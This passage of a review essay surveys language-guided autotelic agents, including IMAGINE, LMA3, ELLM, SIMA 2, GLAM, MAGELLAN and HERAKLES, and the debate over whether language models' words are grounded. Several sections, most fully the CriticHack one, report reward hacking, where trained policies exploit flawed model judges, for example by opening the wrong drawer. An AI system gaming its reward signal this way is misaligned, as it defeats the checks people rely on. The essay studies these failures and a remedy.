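### The Vygotskian argument

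The idea behind IMAGINE goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Young children often talk to themselves while they play or work on a problem. According to *Private speech*, Piaget thought this showed that they could not yet take another person's perspective. Vygotsky thought they were learning to direct themselves. In his account, a parent first guides a child by naming things, pointing out what matters and suggesting the next step. The child later says such things aloud when alone, and eventually silently, as inner speech.

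In their 2022 essay on language and culture, Colas and colleagues use this account to argue that autotelic agents should learn from people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hearing one word in many situations prompts a learner to look for what they have in common, so words help it form categories.
2. Sentences are made of reusable parts, so a learner can understand and produce descriptions of things it has never met.
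3. What people choose to describe reflects what they find worth noticing and doing, which an agent could not discover alone.
4. A learner that can produce such descriptions for itself can go on without the people who taught it.

IMAGINE illustrates all four. It learns the category "plant" from words and invents new sentences. It adopts its partner's interest in objects and can eventually do without most of the partner's comments. The essay calls the agent's invented goals a form of inner speech. Changing a word and working out what the new sentence would require is much easier than imagining a new outcome by altering images or movements.

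### Evidence from children

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, review the research on children and find considerable support for Vygotsky. Self-directed speech usually appears at age two or three and is common until about eight. When children solve puzzles by moving rings between poles to match a pattern, they talk to themselves more if the puzzle is harder. In one experiment, children did worse at these puzzles if they had to keep saying something irrelevant, which blocks inner speech, but not if they had to tap a foot. Performance fell most among the children who normally talked to themselves the most, though only when they had been told to plan ahead.

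Other results are less favourable. In a study of children aged 5 to 17, only the five-year-olds did better when they spoke aloud more. Blocking inner speech has no consistent effect on adults doing such puzzles. *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* describes both positive and negative effects of self-directed speech, with benefits when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the child.

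In most of these experiments, children carry out a task that an adult has set. The results suggest that speech helps children plan and remember rules, but IMAGINE uses language to invent goals. Sigaud and colleagues cite more relevant evidence that deaf children without access to a full sign language, and children neglected in Romanian orphanages, were less able to combine ideas and imagine situations. But the neglected children had been deprived of much more than language, so it is hard to know how much of their difficulty was due to language.

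### Objections from neuroscience and from IMAGINE itself

The main objection is that people can think without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, point to people whose brain damage severely impairs their use of both words and grammar. Many of them can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In brain imaging of healthy people, the areas that process language respond strongly to sentences but not to non-linguistic reasoning tasks.

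Others disagree. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports reasoning difficulties in people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and in people with delayed language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues from linguistic theory that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. The cases of preserved reasoning seem more decisive. Even a few of them show that an adult can reason without language, whereas brain damage that impairs both abilities may have affected two separate systems.

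However, the Vygotskian argument is mainly about development, and an adult with aphasia learned to think while they still had language. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their firmest conclusion to mature brains and call the evidence on children "complex and controversial". They also accept that language is a powerful way to pass on culture. The objection therefore does little to weaken the third step of the argument, which is about what people find worth doing.

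It has more force against the claim that IMAGINE needs language to invent goals. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that a symbol need not be linguistic, since "9" represents the same number as "nine". IMAGINE's words are already arbitrary codes, because the agent starts with no information about any word except that it differs from the others. If the researchers replaced "grow" with 17 and "tree" with 42 in every sentence, the agent would learn just as well. It needs a separate, reusable symbol for each part of a goal, and a partner who uses those symbols consistently. An agent that formed such symbols from its own skills could in principle use the same swapping rule.

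Colas and colleagues did not compare IMAGINE with an agent of that kind. They also left out agents with images as goals, arguing that the comparison would be unfair because scenes in Playground are random. A target image of a dog and a lion is useless when the scene contains three red cats. This is a good reason to prefer abstract goals, but it doesn't show that the abstraction has to come from language.

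Learning from people can also narrow what an agent tries. Colas and colleagues mention that cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of a Sun-centred one. IMAGINE has a small version of this problem because it will never aim for anything its partner's vocabulary cannot describe.

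## A language model as the source of goals, descriptions and judgements

IMAGINE's rule for inventing goals and the program that described its behaviour both had a small vocabulary. A language model could invent goals and describe behaviour with a far larger vocabulary, because it learned from text that contains many descriptions of what people do and what they want to do next. Colas and colleagues tried this in 2023 with LMA3, an agent that gets its goals, descriptions and scores from ChatGPT. They gave it no list of goals and wrote no scoring functions.

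### Three jobs in a text-based kitchen

LMA3 plays CookingWorld, a text-only game. The agent enters a command such as "slice yellow potato", and the game returns a sentence describing the result. The kitchen holds seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. The game has 143 possible actions, but only about 30 to 50 are available at any moment. For example, the agent can't cut anything until it has picked up the knife.

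ChatGPT has three roles, each with its own prompt:

- The goal generator receives a transcript of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It proposes a new goal and splits it into two to four of the old ones.
- The relabeller receives the transcript of an episode and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each. This is hindsight relabelling in words.
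- The judge receives the transcript and a list of goals, and answers yes or no for each.

The agent begins with random actions. For the next 4,000 episodes, it picks at random from the goals it has already reached. After that, it starts to use the goal generator.

### From a proposal to a stored skill

One of the proposals in the paper was to "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". The goal generator split it into picking up the apple, taking the potato, placing the potato in the cabinet and placing the apple in the cupboard. The rest of such an episode might go like this:

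1. The agent looks up the list of actions stored under each subgoal and carries out the four lists in order. With a probability of 20%, it breaks off the last list at a random point.
2. It spends the remaining steps on random actions, favouring those it has rarely taken. Suppose it happens to open the dishwasher.
3. The relabeller reads the transcript and lists achievements such as "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" (step 9) and "open the dishwasher" (step 14).
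4. The judge checks the main goal, the four subgoals and everything on the relabeller's list.
5. For each new description that passes, the agent stores all its actions from the start of the episode up to the step named. If it already has a list for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

"Put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" is now a skill, and the goal generator can use it as a subgoal in later proposals.

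### Nine thousand descriptions

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goals. This figure counts wordings, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" are two goals. Colas and colleagues therefore also measured diversity by the stem of each goal's first word, using a formula from ecology:

$$D^q = \Big(\sum_s p_s^{\,q}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

Here p_s is the share of goals that begin with stem s. With q = 0, the formula counts the stems. As q approaches 1, it also accounts for how evenly the goals are spread across them. If half the goals begin with "cook" and half with "cut", the result is 2, but if 90% begin with "cook" and 10% with "cut", it is about 1.4.

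To check whether the agents had learned anything people would want, the researchers also wrote 69 test goals, mostly by pairing actions with objects, as in "slice the red apple". LMA3 never received this list. It had often done these things but described them in other words, so the researchers searched its stored action lists with an exact detector. The table gives the share of test goals they found.

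| Agent | Test goals found | Diversity of its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | 98% | Highest |
| Without abstract examples in the relabeller's prompt | 99% | Lower |
| Also without the goal generator | 98% | Slightly lower still |
| Without abstract examples or step-by-step reasoning | 96% | Much lower |
| Agent trained on the 69 goals with an exact scorer | 100% | Restricted to the 69 |

Removing the goal generator made little difference. It mostly proposed recipes, which Colas and colleagues attributed to the narrowness of the kitchen. The relabeller mattered more, and it was sensitive to its prompt. In the full version, the researchers replaced 11 simple example answers with more abstract ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". LMA3 then collected more goals that combined or repeated actions, and slightly more that used category words such as "vegetable",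 so some of its abstraction came from the researchers' own examples.

Even so, its goals go well beyond IMAGINE's. They include "cook two red ingredients", "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple", and some use words that aren't in the game's vocabulary. It is less clear how many of the 9,000 goals the agent had mastered, because the judge that had approved the goals also scored the researchers' tests on samples of 200.

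### How often the judge was wrong

Colas and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 100 transcripts, 56 of them successes and 44 failures. It missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures.

These error rates are a bigger problem when success is rare. Suppose they also hold for a hard goal that the agent reaches in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge would accept 91 of the 100 successes and 81 of the 900 failures, so 47% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. LMA3's rule for storing skills could make this worse, because the agent keeps the shortest list of actions for each goal, and a list that leaves out a necessary step is often shorter than a correct one. A single wrong verdict could therefore replace a working skill with a faulty one, and longer correct attempts would never replace it.

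The step numbers also determine where a stored skill ends. One example answer that the researchers wrote for the relabeller gives step 84 for cutting a potato. In the accompanying transcript, the agent picks up the potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, so a skill that ended at step 84 would not include the slicing.

The discovered goals also include "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". The test goals suggest that the kitchen contains only two potatoes, one red and one yellow. If so, the relabeller described something that could not have happened, and the judge accepted it. Both are ChatGPT with different prompts, so the judge is a weak check on the relabeller.

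### What a fixed kitchen leaves untested

Every episode starts in the same kitchen, and every action has a predictable result. Colas and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. The goal generator can suggest feasible goals only with information about the kitchen, and a transcript from the same kitchen provides it. A fixed world also allows a very simple learner, which the researchers call an evolutionary algorithm. It varies its lists of actions at random and keeps the shortest that work. Training a neural network would take far more episodes, and each episode cost money. The experiments made about 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400. The researchers estimated that training a large network that generalised well would raise the cost of a single run from about $240 to more than $20,000.

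LMA3 puts the apple in the cupboard by replaying a fixed list of commands. If someone moved the apple to another room, the agent would issue the same commands and fail. The study therefore does not show whether the skills generalise, which Colas and colleagues say was not their subject. The sentence "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" covers many situations, but only ChatGPT's judgements reflect that breadth. The policy uses the sentence only as a label for a list of actions, and a number would work just as well. LMA3 also does not track its learning progress, which *MAGELLAN* (2025) later estimated for goals expressed in language.

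### ELLM rewards a resemblance between sentences

An earlier system, ELLM, uses a language model to suggest goals but not to judge them. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and a language model suggests what to do next. After the agent acts, a captioner describes what has just happened. The reward depends on how closely this caption resembles one of the suggestions g₁, g₂ and so on:

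$$R = \max_i \cos\big(E(\text{caption}),\, E(g_i)\big) \ \text{ if this exceeds a threshold, otherwise } 0$$

Here E is a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode.

Du and colleagues changed the game to make common sense more useful. Crafter normally has one all-purpose action, which attacks a zombie but eats a plant. They added combinations of verbs and nouns, so the agent could also try to eat the zombie. ELLM unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with an exact list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but 32% of the goals the agent was rewarded for went against common sense.

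In a second test, a simulated robot had to put misplaced household objects where people would expect to find them. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. It recognised 88% to 94% of the wrong places, depending on the room, but only 50% to 88% of the right ones. ELLM explored better than the methods it was compared with in three of the four rooms.

ELLM can reward only what its captioner can describe. If the captioner cannot describe building a bridge, the agent gets no reward for building one, however often the language model suggests it. Colas and colleagues point out that someone also has to know roughly what the agent might do before they can write or train a captioner. And because each caption covers a single moment, ELLM cannot reward a goal such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. LMA3 can reward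 such goals because its judge reads the whole transcript.

LMA3 has no separate captioner only because the people who wrote its game had already described every event in words, which ELLM uses a captioner to do. Teodorescu and colleagues recommended text worlds for this kind of research partly because a goal in words is much easier to relate to a text observation than to an image.

Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on about 1,750 labels, some human and some synthetic. It rarely missed an achievement but often reported one that had not happened. With this captioner, ELLM performed worse but still fairly well. But the researchers used it only for actions that had succeeded, so the game still filtered out many possible mistakes.

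Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, doubt that ELLM would succeed outside the altered game. In the original Crafter, their variant of ELLM did no better than an agent with only a novelty reward. The variant followed a fixed list of expert instructions and compared them with images, so this is not quite a test of ELLM. Their tests of similarity scores are more convincing. They took recordings that matched an instruction and broke the match by adding "do not" to the instruction, playing the recording backwards or swapping the order of two steps, but the scores stayed high.

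Huang and colleagues also compared two kinds of artificial error and found that rewarding failures hurt learning more than ignoring successes did. This makes sense because a false reward teaches an agent to repeat a mistake, while an agent that misses a reward keeps searching. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their agents collected rewards for easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of learning the harder ones the instructions called for.

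### Successors in 3D games and on robots

Models that take images or video as well as text have since made it possible to use this approach outside text-based environments. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. One copy of Google's Gemini model sets the agent tasks, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

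The agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a survival game that was new to it. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, its average score passed 50 on all of them and exceeded the average for experienced human players. But these scores came from the same judge that provided the reward, so they could partly reflect behaviour that the judge overrates. A second test, in which people told the agent step by step how to progress through the game, is better evidence. After practising tasks set by Gemini, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

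Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, come closer to LMA3. Before anyone gives their robot a task, a team of language-model agents proposes things to try, such as "I wonder what happens if I lift the lever straight up into the air." The system scores each proposal as

$$\text{score} = N \times 4\,\bar r\,(1 - \bar r)$$

where N is higher for rarely tried combinations of objects and skills, and r̄ is a cautious estimate of the robot's success rate with the skills required. In one round all the proposals were equally novel. Closing a drawer had an r̄ of 0.9 and scored 0.36, and putting a cloth in the drawer had an r̄ of 0.05 and scored 0.19. Lifting a tissue box had an r̄ of 0.19 and won with 0.62. The robot failed to lift the box in four attempts, which led the system to propose a new routine for centring its grip.

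After 50 rounds of play, the robot succeeded in 43.8% of trials on unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 23.2% for an existing system that had not played. Most of this gain came from better planning and checking, which let the new team of agents reach 36.3% without any play. In the same comparison, play on randomly chosen tasks raised the success rate to 38.3%, and play on tasks chosen by the formula raised it to 44.3%. On a real robot, skills from play raised the number of successes at two cube-handling tasks from 24 to 31 in 80 trials, which could be chance. The gain was clearer on two other tasks, where successes rose from 2 to 15 in 60 trials.

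*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) describes EXIF, a method that builds on the relabeller's role instead. One language-model agent explores first and then writes instructions that fit what it did. A second agent trains on these examples, and its weaknesses determine what the first explores next. Exploring before writing instructions seems sensible, given how little LMA3's goal generator contributed.

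### Visual judges that overlook the wrong drawer

Judging from video is harder than judging from a transcript, because the model must first work out what happened. *RoboReward* (2026) documents simple mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained for robotics. The model gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer, and 5 out of 5 for holding a toy monkey above a towel when it should have placed the toy on the towel.

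Several groups have tried to make such judges stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that answered yes or no accepted too many failed attempts, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false successes. In *Tether* (2026), a robot practises moving objects between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and an attempt counts as a success only if a separate image-matching check agrees with the model. Other researchers train models specifically to score robots, although *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) argues for using an existing model unchanged.

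The most worrying evidence comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model built to judge robots from video. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Training signal | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened a wrong one |
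|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back in the images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In simulation, Robometer was barely better than chance at telling successes from failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure of this kind 54% of the time. Across all failures the figure was 85%, but in most of those the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. Like the success rate, this higher figure makes Robometer look more successful than it was.

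Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large changes to a policy. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each course of behaviour τ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\; e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The simulated robot initially opened the right drawer 17% of the time and a wrong one 14% of the time. If the factor is 2 for both outcomes and 1 for every other failure, these figures rise to 26% and 21%. Opening a wrong drawer can therefore become more common if the judge scores it well above the robot's usual failures, even if it scores no higher than opening the right one.

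This gives researchers a way to predict the problem before training. In a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause it. In that arrangement, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. Their remedy is to redraw the video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and to score that version. A robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. The remedy worked in both tasks, but it targets only this kind of mistake.

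### Borrowed concepts

All this supports the objection that LMA3 and its successors borrow their concepts from a language model and have no other source to check them against. ChatGPT had already taken whatever grasp of tidiness it had from human text before LMA3 acted in the kitchen, and the agent added only a list of commands. If the model that judges success is wrong, the agent learns a false meaning. A robot that trains on Robometer's scores learns, in effect, that "open the middle drawer" means opening any drawer. Luo and colleagues could detect this error because they knew which drawer they wanted opened and had an independent record of what moved. An agent that invents its own goals and scores them with the same model has no independent knowledge of the goal or record of the outcome.

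Colas and colleagues answer the first part of the objection by pointing out that people inherit their goals too. We clap to encourage others, try to finish college, or learn the piano because we grew up among people who do these things. Artificial agents should inherit goals as well, but they learn too slowly for people to teach them in real time. The researchers therefore use a language model as a "crude" model of human interests and common sense.

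This is a good answer to the complaint about where the concepts came from. A child's idea of tidiness is no less real because it came from her parents, but she eventually decides for herself whether a room is tidy, and may disagree with them. IMAGINE took a step in this direction, since it learned its own goal-achievement function and could carry on when its partner was absent. LMA3, by contrast, could not tell without ChatGPT whether it had reached any of its 9,000 goals, and nothing that happens in the kitchen changes how ChatGPT judges them. Colas and colleagues suggest training smaller scoring functions to imitate the language model, mainly to save money. The agent could then judge its goals without ChatGPT, though it would probably make many of the same errors.

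The answer also assumes that a language model is a fair substitute for human interests. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing five language models with 175 people in a game where players choose which of six potions to brew and work out the recipes by trial and error. The people tended to explore, learn several recipes and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly kept brewing potions they had already solved. Both models did better than people during practice, but their performance dropped sharply in a surprise test on all the potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour, but its runs varied much less than people's did. Telling models to act like human participants made little difference.

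Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. Their players also picked goals from a fixed menu, so the experiment tested a model's choice of goals but not its understanding of them. For LMA3, the findings therefore count more against using ChatGPT to pick the goals than against using it to describe what the agent has done.

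## Language models that learn by acting

LMA3 left its language model unchanged. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) made the language model the agent and trained it on the results of its own actions. Their method, GLAM, is meant to achieve what they call functional grounding. A model's words are functionally grounded if the way it processes them fits a particular environment well enough for it to predict and control what happens there.

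### Choosing an action by scoring words

The environment, BabyAI-Text, is a grid world that the agent experiences only through written descriptions. The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. In each episode, it gets one task, such as going to an object, putting one object next to another, or finding the key that matches a locked door. The room also contains eight irrelevant objects, and the agent earns a reward only for completing the task.

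Carta and colleagues used Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At each step, its prompt contains the possible commands, the goal, the last three descriptions of the room and the last two actions. The model doesn't write a reply. Instead, GLAM calculates how likely the model would be to continue the prompt with each command, by multiplying the probabilities of the command's tokens:

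$$P(a \mid p) = \frac{\prod_j P_{LM}(w_j \mid p, w_{<j})}{\text{sum of the same product over all the commands}}$$

Here p is the prompt, a is a command and w₁, w₂ and so on are its tokens. Suppose the goal is a red ball straight ahead, and the products are 0.006 for "go forward", 0.003 for "turn left" and 0.001 for the other four commands together. The agent then goes forward with probability 60%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, compares the reward that follows with the reward the agent expected. It then adjusts the whole network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

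Choosing this way lets the model use what it learned from text as early as the first step, but it is slow because the model has to process every command separately.

### Fast learning and uneven transfer

The model succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same network without most of its pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a standard agent for text games. An agent that received the grid as symbols, which are easier to learn from than descriptions, reached almost 40%.

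Pretraining also made the model less sensitive to useless commands and irrelevant objects. When the task was to go to an object, adding commands such as "sleep" and "think" did not change how fast it learned. When the number of irrelevant objects rose from 4 to 16, its success rate fell by 14%, compared with 38% for the agent with symbols.

Carta and colleagues then changed the words without further training. New nouns, such as "tree", had no effect. Invented names, such as "faze dax", lowered the success rate by only 13%. Carta and colleagues conclude that the model had grounded the words that describe the room's geometry, such as "in front" and "steps".

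Other changes were much more damaging:

- Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", reduced the success rate by 87%, to 12%. The model had managed only 1% with these synonyms before its training in the grid world, so a little of what it learned did carry over.
- The model had practised picking up one object and then going to another. When it had to pick up two objects in turn, it succeeded 12% of the time, against 7% before training and 5% for random actions. It had never fully mastered the two-part tasks in training, so this was a harsh test of recombination.
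- In French, it succeeded at going to an object only 2% of the time, while random actions succeed 30% of the time. Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences, but that did not help.

The researchers also tested whether the model needed to act or could learn just as well by imitation. They trained copies of Flan-T5 on 400,000 recorded steps from the task of going to an object. One copy imitated a program that never fails at this task, and another imitated the model that had learned by acting.

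| How the model learned | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| By acting | 82% | 74% |
| By imitating the program | 73% | 63% |
| By imitating the model that had acted | 69% | 70% |

Learning by acting gave the best results, perhaps because a model that imitates a perfect program gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. But the evidence that acting helps with new words is weak. The difference between 74% and 70% is within the margin of error, and the second imitator performed no worse when the words changed.

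### Millions of goals, most of them impossible

GLAM's agent practised tasks drawn at random, which is reasonable when there are only a few kinds. With a very large set of goals, an agent needs to choose which ones to practise. The usual measure of learning progress is not much help, because the agent cannot calculate it for a goal it has never tried. The agent in *MAGELLAN* predicts its progress instead.

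The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only environment based on IMAGINE's Playground. Little-Zoo has a food chain in which water makes plants grow, grown plants feed herbivores, and grown herbivores feed carnivores. A goal consists of an instruction and a scene, for example "grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent must water the carrot seed, feed the grown carrot to the cow and feed the grown cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions. Without the water, the same instruction would be impossible.

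There are 25 things in this world: six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water. A goal combines one of two verbs, "grasp" or "grow", with a target and four things in the scene:

$$2 \times 25 \times 25^4 = 19{,}531{,}250$$

About 92% of these goals are impossible, and nearly all the others only require grasping something. Training on the full set would have taken too much computation, so the researchers sampled 25,000 goals for their main experiment. Roughly 20,000 of these were impossible, 4,000 involved grasping and 800 involved growing plants. Only about 160 were about herbivores and 30 about carnivores.

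### How the agent predicts its own progress

The agent is a smaller version of Flan-T5, trained with a successor to GLAM. A second copy of the same language model acts as the competence predictor:

1. It reads the goal and the scene, and turns them into a list of numbers.
2. A small network converts these numbers into C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed at goal g.
3. Training compares these estimates with the results of the 5,000 most recent attempts, and adjusts both the small network and the copy of the language model.
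4. The system keeps the last 100 versions of the predictor. Learning progress is the difference between what the newest and the oldest of these predict:

$$LP(g) = \lvert C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g) \rvert$$

The agent picks goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20% during training.

Suppose the agent has recently practised growing tomatoes but has never tried to grow carrots, and water is available for both. The predictions might be:

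| Goal | Old prediction | New prediction | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow tomato | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Grow carrot (never tried) | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Grasp rabbit | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Grow desk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

If these were the only goals, the agent's non-random choices would be 40% tomatoes, 36% carrots and 24% the rabbit, which it has begun to forget how to grasp. A separate record for each goal would show no progress for carrots. The predictor shows some because it represents the two plants similarly, so an update for one changes the prediction for the other. The agent will also rarely choose to practise growing desks, the kind of goal that IMAGINE could not rule out.

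### Comparison with records and expert groups

The most direct alternative is to stop training regularly and test the agent on every goal, which is accurate but takes far too much computation with 25,000 goals. Keeping a separate record of past attempts for each goal takes less. Either method can also work on groups of goals if an expert groups the goals first. In these experiments, one of the expert groups contained all the impossible goals.

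After 500,000 episodes, the agent with MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time on each of the four kinds of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals at random or kept separate records did not reach that level. An agent with expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than the MAGELLAN agent because it could dismiss 20,000 impossible goals as a single group.

The researchers also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agents had never practised. These are the average errors over the course of training:

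| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp something | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The method with separate records predicts failure for every goal it has not seen, so it scored perfectly on carnivores only because the agent trained with it never learned to grow any. MAGELLAN did almost as well as the method that used expert-defined groups, even though it was not given those groups.

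In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent had just started to make progress with carnivores, MAGELLAN rated the new carnivore goals as promising, and the agent kept learning about as fast as with expert groups. MAGELLAN had no such advantage when the agent was not making progress on anything.

The predictor learned which goals are similar partly from the agent's own successes and failures, not just from the text used to train the language model. Before the predictor was trained, its representations of the goals were not usefully grouped. Afterwards, achievable goals of the same kind lay close together, and impossible goals lay apart from them, in clusters that reflected why they were impossible. Predictions were poor when the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the small network.

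### Turning mastered goals into single steps

Many of the same researchers later built an agent that reuses the goals it has mastered (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025, *HERAKLES*). A language model with 7 billion parameters chooses subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out in Crafter, the survival game used to test ELLM. The small network receives images, while the language model receives a text description of the scene.

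At first, the language model can use only basic actions. If it collects wood by combining several of them, the small network trains on the whole sequence until it can collect wood by itself. The language model can then use "collect wood" as one step towards making a pickaxe. A competence predictor like MAGELLAN's determines which goals the language model can use this way. If it predicts that the small network has a 90% chance of success at a goal, the language model gets that option 90% of the time. Every goal keeps a small minimum chance of being offered, because otherwise the small network might never practise the ones it is bad at.

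HERAKLES learned more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them when they stopped making progress on harder goals. It also transferred well to some new goals. It collected four pieces of wood almost as reliably as one (91% and 92%), although it had practised collecting only one. It made a wooden sword, which it had never practised, in 40% of attempts, compared with 47% for the wooden pickaxe it had practised. An agent that used only basic actions made the pickaxe in 75% of attempts but never made the sword. HERAKLES's results for the sword varied widely between runs, so the 40% figure is only a rough estimate.

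HERAKLES did equally well in Crafter when its goal used a synonym, asking it to "acquire" wood, and so did most of the methods it was compared with. GLAM may have failed on synonyms in BabyAI-Text because that experiment changed the commands themselves, whose probabilities training had adjusted directly, rather than the goal that the agent read. Carta and colleagues attributed GLAM's failure to overfitting to the wording of the actions, which fits this explanation.

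MAGELLAN chose the goals in this experiment too, but only from 17 that came with the game. HERAKLES must be given both its goals and the tests for success, and its designers list inventing goals as future work.

### The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Functional grounding matters more if a language model's words have no meaning before it acts, as Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The training data of a model that learns only to predict text contains the expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate, however much text there is.

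They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Small talk goes well because the octopus can repeat the sort of thing people say. But it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so when the other islander asks about building a coconut catapult, it has no idea what the words refer to. It also can't help when a bear chases her and she needs to make a weapon from sticks.

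Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models answer such questions sensibly, so the octopus example was a poor guide to what models would be able to write. This does not refute the argument itself, because an octopus could give excellent advice about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out from a pile of fruit.

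Bender and Koller's argument concerns only models trained on form alone, and they accept that other data could teach some meaning. For example, they say that a model that reads a great deal of computer code but never sees what any program does could not learn to run a program. Tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, they add, would give the model partial grounding.

### A reply based on the history of the model

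Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply starts from theories of how brain states come to represent things. On these theories, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning has preserved the state for that reason.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since the text people write carries information about the world they live in. The connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it because they learned about it from others.

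The second condition is harder to meet, because training to predict text rewards a model for predicting words, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that further training usually solves this problem. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, the training preserves the internal states that help it do so, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their main example is a model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board without being told the rules or shown a board. When researchers altered this representation so that a piece changed sides, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

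If history matters in this way, a model that had the same weights as a trained one by chance would not refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. They also hold that a model needs neither images nor a body for grounding, and that adding them is not enough to provide it.

The reply has met several objections. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (2026) argues that text prediction produces representations of which words occur together, and that further training directs them towards what people believe. If all of a chatbot's raters believed the same myth, training would reward repeating it. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper objected that an ordinary industrial controller also has internal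 states that engineers chose because they guide successful behaviour. This objection shows how little their kind of grounding requires, but it is less damaging to a theory that does not equate grounding with understanding.

### What the two experiments add

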